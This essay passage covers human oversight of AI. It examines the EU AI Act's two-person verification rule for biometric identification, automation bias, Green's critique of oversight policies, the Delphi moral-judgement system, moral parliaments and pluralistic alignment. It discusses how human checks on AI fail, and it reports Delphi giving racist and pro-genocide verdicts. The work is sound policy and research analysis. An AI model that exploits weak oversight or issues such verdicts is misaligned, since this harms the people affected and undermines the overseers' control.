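Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and would then have to apply the EU's AI Act. Article 14(5) of the Act concerns *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. One example is a camera system used to find wanted people in a station. The term doesn't include phone unlocking or passport gates, which only check whether a person is who they claim to be. The rule would not cover Diella's work on tenders.

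Under Article 14(5), an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Requiring two confirmations is a sensible default where stopping the wrong person is worse than missing the right one, though it could delay a search for a missing child.

The two-person requirement has wide exceptions. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The Act's general duty of human oversight still applies, but one person may be enough. The Act's consolidated text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used exclusively for military,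 defence or national security purposes.

The rule also does not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026 moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, none of which alters the two-person requirement. Systems already on the market by the new date need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys a system in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the rule applies, even in a country that makes no exception for the police.

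An example with invented numbers shows what a second person could add. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted. The system identifies nine of the ten and wrongly flags 100 others. A careful checker confirms 90% of the correct matches and 20% of the wrong ones. A hurried checker confirms 95% of the correct matches and 50% of the wrong ones.

| Human check | Correct matches confirmed | Wrong matches confirmed |
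|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 |
| One careful person | 8.1 | 20 |
| Two careful people, independent errors | 7.3 | 4 |
| Two careful people, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Two hurried people, independent errors | 8.1 | 25 |

When one person carefully checks each match, most of the people the police stop are still innocent. With a second independent check, most of those stopped are wanted, though the police miss nearly one more wanted person. But two hurried checkers let through more wrong matches than one careful checker, so the value of the two-person rule depends on how the checkers work.

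### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and to overlook evidence against it. A guard shows this bias by confirming a false match because the system is usually right, or by ignoring a suspicious person because the system raised no alarm. The AI Act mentions automation bias by name and requires developers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this puts too much of the duty on developers, since the bias also depends on the conditions in which people work.

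Experiments suggest that awareness is a weak protection. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how 528 people chose job candidates for 16 occupations, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. The researchers created the AI's bias themselves, so the experiment shows how far people can follow a biased system but doesn't measure how often they encounter one.

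*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) describes an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A person who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice a pattern that would be obvious across a thousand.

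Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing improved their results, but a faulty AI still reduced accuracy. The participants had no duty to check the AI, so officials assigned to check an AI might be more alert.

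Human reviewers can catch fewer of an AI's mistakes when rejecting an answer takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a mistake accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. A border guard faces the same incentive if refusing a match means writing a report but confirming one takes only a click.

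Matching unfamiliar faces is also hard. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of similar faces that a passport system had picked from a large database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Daily use of a system is therefore poor evidence of the "competence" that Article 14(5) requires.

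### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required officials to keep the discretion to override an algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

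Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and seldom notice an algorithm's biases. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. On this view, a human check can be worse than none if a government would have rejected the system without it.

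Green wants institutions to take over most of this burden. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Albania could do something similar by running Diella on past tenders, including any that courts have found to be rigged, and publishing the results before Diella advises on a live tender.

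One reply is that the first step is too sweeping. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial rejected many of the AI's false alarms while the programme found more cancers overall, so people can check an AI well when they are skilled and can see the evidence themselves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such people need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct and the right intentions. Green could accept all of this, since an agency would have to provide this kind of evidence.

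Defenders of the AI Act can also say that it does not rely on human oversight alone, since it sets requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management. This answers the charge that oversight replaces other safeguards, but not the worry that two signatures will make officials more willing to use a system they would otherwise question. That worry, the second step of Green's argument, is harder to test than the first step because nobody can observe which systems a government would have rejected without the rule. It is most convincing where an agency cannot name a case in which a checker stopped anything.

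### What makes the second person a real check

A second person needs evidence that did not come from the first search. Facial recognition searches a large database for the closest likeness, so even its wrong answers tend to look right, and two people comparing the same pair of pictures may well make the same mistake. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, for stealing watches after a search matched a blurred image from a shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph. A security contractor had picked Williams out of a set of photographs, but had seen only the same video, not the theft itself. A 2024 settlement bars Detroit police from arresting someone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. Evidence of where Williams had been that day would have been a better check than another look at the picture.

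The second person should also not see the first verdict. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some saw a label saying that a computer or a person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. The label shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, whether the earlier verdict was attributed to a computer or a person. Hiding a colleague's opinion therefore matters as much as hiding the machine's. Article 14(5) requires separate verification, but it does not explicitly require that the first verdict be hidden from the second checker. Checkers will usually know that the system has proposed a match, so an organisation could mix in pairs that the system rejected to keep checkers from assuming that every pair is probably the same person.

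A rule can require that checkers have enough time and authority, but providing them is harder. If a checker has only ten seconds for each match, or a supervisor who complains about delays, the two people who sign will have had little chance to disagree. An Albanian official whose job depended on the prime minister would also find it hard to reject Diella's choice. Somebody outside the chain of command, such as a court or a separate review body, could refuse more easily.

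An organisation can find out whether its checkers would refuse by giving them cases with known answers. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The AI Act requires the logs of remote identification systems to show who verified each match. With similar records of refusals, a regulator could look for second checkers who have confirmed thousands of matches and never rejected one.

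## Moral verdicts from one system, and ways to keep several moral views in play

A regulator can plant a false face match to test the people who check matches, because the regulator knows who is in each photograph. Moral questions rarely allow such a test. For example, people disagree about whether assisted dying is wrong, so nobody can plant an answer that everyone would recognise as a mistake. This makes an AI's moral judgement hard to measure, but researchers have still built systems that give moral verdicts.

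### How Delphi learned its verdicts

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle put a system called Delphi online. Visitors could describe any act and get a short verdict on it. Delphi rated "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. AI2 (2021) reported that Delphi received millions of inputs in its first few weeks.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe building Delphi by combining four existing collections of moral judgements into 1.7 million questions and answers, then training a language model to predict the answers. The judgements came mainly from educated white Americans who do small paid tasks online. Software produced some of the items by negating or extending what people had written, so people made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements.

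Delphi's verdicts depended partly on context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On situations it had not seen in training, its verdicts matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. According to GeekWire, the figure was a little over 80% in public use.

These figures measure agreement with crowdworkers. If most of them shared a prejudice, Delphi would score best by repeating it. The comparison with GPT-4 also favours Delphi, because the test questions came from the same collections as Delphi's training data. GPT-3, an older model, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% once its instructions included some examples, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from being trained on the kind of answer the test required.

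Visitors soon found that they could easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers from Delphi, according to Carnegie Council. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and it later required visitors to accept a set of conditions. Jiang and colleagues describe other failures, such as a verdict that eating with the left hand is normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

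The researchers also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that gave a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a particular group, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it disagreed with only 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have described how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them. The researchers needed a standard other than the crowd's opinion to call any of these disagreements errors, and they used the Declaration.

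### The criticism of Delphi and its developers' reply

Delphi's developers called it a model of *descriptive* ethics, meaning that it predicted what people think is right, whether or not they are correct. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reply that a system that answers "it's wrong" tells people what they ought to do, whatever its developers intended. They also point out that some of Delphi's verdicts, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, were not about morality.

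Talat and colleagues mainly object to averaging, which they call the "tyranny of the mean". In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the true weight. They think treating morality the same way is a category error, because an ox has one weight that people can check. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. A model that learned from a crowd there could learn the prejudice too.

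Someone who believes in moral truths can deny that this is a category error, because Condorcet's theorem could apply to moral questions if such truths exist. But a widespread prejudice violates both of the theorem's conditions, so averaging would fail in the Roma case even if the moral question had a correct answer.

Talat and colleagues also argue that a society's morality changes through open disagreement, as it did over slavery, and that people need to be able to contest a moral verdict. Delphi gave them no way to do so. No single crowdworker was responsible for its new verdicts, and the workers had no control over how it used their answers.

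In their 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jiang and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that studying many people's judgements could reveal common moral patterns. Rawls later added that moral principles must be able to correct those judgements. Jiang and colleagues argue that starting from examples leaves less room for researchers' own values than starting from rules, but also introduces the crowd's biases.

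The researchers tried two remedies. First, they trained Delphi on corrected answers to visitors' questions, many of them about race or gender, which reduced its disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also combined Delphi with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and used a program to find the verdict that best fitted both. This improved accuracy by 3.7% on questions that visitors had designed to trick Delphi, but reduced it by 2.0% on ordinary ones. The rules give some protection against the crowd's mistakes, but somebody still has to choose which rules to use.

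The article says that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions, but leaves open whether a better system should ever advise people. This disclaimer makes clear what the developers claim for Delphi, but it does not give people a way to challenge Delphi's verdicts.

### Why high ratings do not show that advice is correct

More recent models explain their moral verdicts, and people often like the explanations. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found the AI's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in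 nuance. In a companion study, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of other members of the public.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked Americans to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without saying which were which. *The Psychologist* reports that participants tended to rate the AI's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. The human answers came from university students, a weaker comparison than Appiah.

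Neither experiment had an independent record of the right answers. Like Delphi's accuracy score, the ratings measure how well the advice suits the people judging it. If 70% of raters hold one view on a divisive question and everyone prefers advice they agree with, an adviser who takes that view will please 70% of them, whether or not it is right. In a society where most people accepted slavery, raters would probably have given an abolitionist's advice low ratings.

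Later research suggests other reasons for caution. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a response to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the AI's apparent advantage to its style. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's reactions to an AI's verdict depend partly on whether it matches their own beliefs. The ratings do show that many people may accept an AI's moral advice. This is a reason to check the advice more carefully, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuade about as well as true ones.

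### The argument for one authority on values

The best argument for relying on a single AI starts from the claim that some moral views, such as the defence of slavery, are mistaken. If so, people can be better or worse at moral judgement. Someone who knows more facts, notices more inconsistencies and has less to gain from a particular answer should be right more often. An AI might eventually surpass everyone in these respects. The reasoning behind preemption then implies that people should replace their own moral judgements with the AI's verdicts.

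Some researchers think AI already reasons about morality better than most people do. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in Falk's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, considers language models "way better" at it than the average person. The argument doesn't require a perfect AI, because people have often been confidently wrong about morality too.

People have no agreed test for whether a moral verdict is correct, but they can detect some failures, such as contradictions, false factual claims or approval of genocide. They can rule out a bad judge by checking for these failures, but they can't use the checks to choose between two consistent, well-informed judges who disagree. The checks are most useful when a moral dispute depends on a fact, such as whether lobsters feel pain. An AI could build a good record on factual questions like that, and people could rely on it for the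 facts while still debating the values.

In some moral disagreements, both sides may also be reasonable. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist's rulings on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist scored how strongly four duties applied in each case, including respect for the patient's choices and avoiding harm. MedEthEx could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only approximate the views of whoever trained it. A disputed moral question may still have a right answer, as some disputed scientific questions did. But when careful experts disagree and nothing can settle the matter, training an AI on one of them gives no reason to think this expert was right.

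Even a reliably correct AI would not automatically have a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that political decisions can be right or wrong and that some people know better than others which are right. But he denies that this knowledge entitles them to power, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that power over people needs a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept, and that reasonable people can dispute who the moral experts are.

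This objection applies only when a verdict binds others, as it would if a hospital let an AI decide which patients may refuse treatment. People remain free to follow an AI's advice in their own lives. Someone might ask in return what gives a majority the right to rule, especially if it decides badly. Estlund defends democracy partly because it tends to decide better than chance. But he thinks accuracy matters only in choosing among ways of deciding that people could reasonably accept, and that rule by a moral expert is not one of them.

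### A parliament of moral theories

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right can take several into account. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's *credence* in it, meaning how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person acts on the result.

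Suppose a donor with £1,000 to give away is 60% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% that animal welfare matters most, and 10% that wild nature matters most. In a parliament of 100, these views get 60, 30 and 10 delegates. The table shows how good each gift is according to each view, from 0 to 100. Splitting the money scores well because the first few hundred pounds given to each cause do the most good.

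| Gift | Human welfare (60 delegates) | Animal welfare (30) | Wild nature (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to clinics | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All to farm animals | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All to forests | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Split among the three | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Under simple majority voting, the human-welfare delegates send all the money to clinics. They would win every later vote too, even though the donor thinks there is a 40% chance that their view is wrong.

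Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. If all the delegates vote for their favourite gift, the three groups would score 60, 30 and 10 on average. The split would give them 80, 60 and 40, so all three groups do better by agreeing to vote for it. Under majority rule, the human-welfare delegates would refuse this deal because they can get 100 without it.

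The agreement has to be binding. If the human-welfare delegates broke it while the others kept it, they would have a 60% chance of scoring 100 and a 40% chance of scoring 80, for an average of 92. Because the parliament is imaginary, the donor can rule out cheating.

Bargaining also lets a small group use its votes where it cares most. Suppose the wild-nature delegates care almost entirely about one decision out of ten. They trade their votes on the other nine for the human-welfare delegates' votes on that one, which raises their chance of winning it from 10% to 70%. If all ten decisions matter equally to the human-welfare delegates, they gain too, because they can expect to win 6.3 decisions (9 × 0.7) instead of 6 (10 × 0.6).

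A lottery can still select an option that most delegates find terrible. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. In the donor's case, the split would win. But if the negotiations failed, human welfare would again get everything, so this version protects smaller groups only when they can reach a deal.

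The main rival method multiplies each theory's credence by how much is at stake under that theory. If losing a forest were 100 times as bad under the wild-nature view as any loss under the other views, the wild-nature view would dominate the decision despite its credence of 10%. In the parliament it would still have only ten votes. But the parliament can be inconsistent. With three equally credible theories, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect.

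The donor chooses delegates according to their own credences, but if an AI used a moral parliament to make decisions for other people, the company that built it would have to choose the delegates for everyone. Cutting animal welfare from 30 delegates to three would greatly weaken it in every negotiation. The company would also decide which options the delegates could consider, so they couldn't vote for a compromise it had left out.

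### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

*Alignment* means getting an AI to act in line with human intentions and values. Common training methods reward the answers people prefer on average, which treats disagreement as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement instead. One of these, *Overton* pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. The table applies all three to the question of whether eating meat is wrong.

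| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out every reasonable answer | Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a requested viewpoint, such as a utilitarian's | It may reduce a group to a stereotype |
| Distributional | Says "yes" 30% of the time if 30% of a chosen population would | It repeats harmful views as often as people hold them |

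Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it is a strange way to advise one person, who would get a single answer drawn at random.

Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that alignment training makes models less representative of people's views. They compared how models and people answered opinion surveys, and measured the distance between the two distributions of answers, where 0 means they are identical. For one version of Meta's LLaMA 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after it. Most of the other models they tested showed the same pattern, but all the models in the study are now old.

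Later work has measured how many views a model covers. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 Americans. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean full coverage. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models with higher coverage tended to be somewhat less politically neutral, so a neutral answer may leave out many people's views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own, which is when the user might most need to hear the others.

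Researchers have also built systems to cover more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several views. It contrasts this approach with Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system in which models representing different communities contribute to an answer and another model merges what they write.

A system can match the overall spread of opinion and still misrepresent every group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two groups of equal size, one with 80% support for a proposal and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the average of 50% right. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that tested Overton pluralism separately for particular countries or social groups, so such a mistake could easily go unnoticed.

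### Asking the public to write an AI's principles

A developer can ask people what rules its AI should follow, instead of learning the public's values from surveys. Anthropic already trained its models with a *constitution*, a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which members of the public supplied the principles.

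1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they judged irrelevant, offensive or unclear, which left 275.
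4. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers kept the statements with the most support across both groups, merged similar ones and turned them into principles.
5. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, then compared them.

To measure support across groups, the researchers multiplied together the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. Suppose one group contains 65% of participants and the other 35%. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees with a second statement but only 60% of the smaller group does, overall support is still 86%, but the score is 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would get in. Community Notes similarly gives extra weight to agreement between people who usually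 disagree.

The model with the public constitution showed less bias than the other model across nine social categories and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. Public involvement therefore need not make a model less capable. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed the public's wishes. *C3AI* (2025), a later project on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows each of its principles.

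*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large group that votes differently from the rest, but does little for a minority scattered across both groups. If a principle would harm 10% of each group and everyone else supports it, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is high enough to be included.

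The number of groups also affects the score. With four groups, a statement that 86% of each supports would score only 0.55 and miss the same cut-off. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, and they acknowledge that this and many of their other choices were subjective. They published the data and code, so others can see what different choices would have produced. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining the public's will with expert intelligence, which could help where people agree on an aim but do not know which rule would achieve it.

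### Whether one model with many views is still one judge

All of these methods still need to exclude some views. If a model reflects opinion exactly, it will repeat prejudice against Roma people wherever that prejudice is common. A filter for unreasonable views can prevent this, but Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population accepts it, so a common prejudice could pass the filter. They also allow restrictions from above, which again raises the question of who sets them. A strict filter might have excluded calls to abolish slavery when few people supported them. A written list of excluded views, with a way to appeal, would at least let people see what a model leaves out and challenge it.

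A model that represents many views can misrepresent them. When one model writes both the case for a view and the case against it, the same misunderstanding can distort both. Using separate models for different communities helps less if another model then merges their answers and decides what to leave out. To check for misrepresentation, people can ask those who hold a view whether the model has described it fairly, which doesn't require settling any moral question. They would also need to ask which views are missing, because a model could describe three views fairly and omit a fourth.

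How much this matters depends on what the model does next. If it sets out several moral views and leaves the choice to the user, it does not have the final say, though it still influences which views the user considers. But an AI that manages a hospital's waiting list has to put one patient first, however many moral views it has considered, and it has the final say if no person or institution can change the order. A patient who loses their place needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the system who can restore it.
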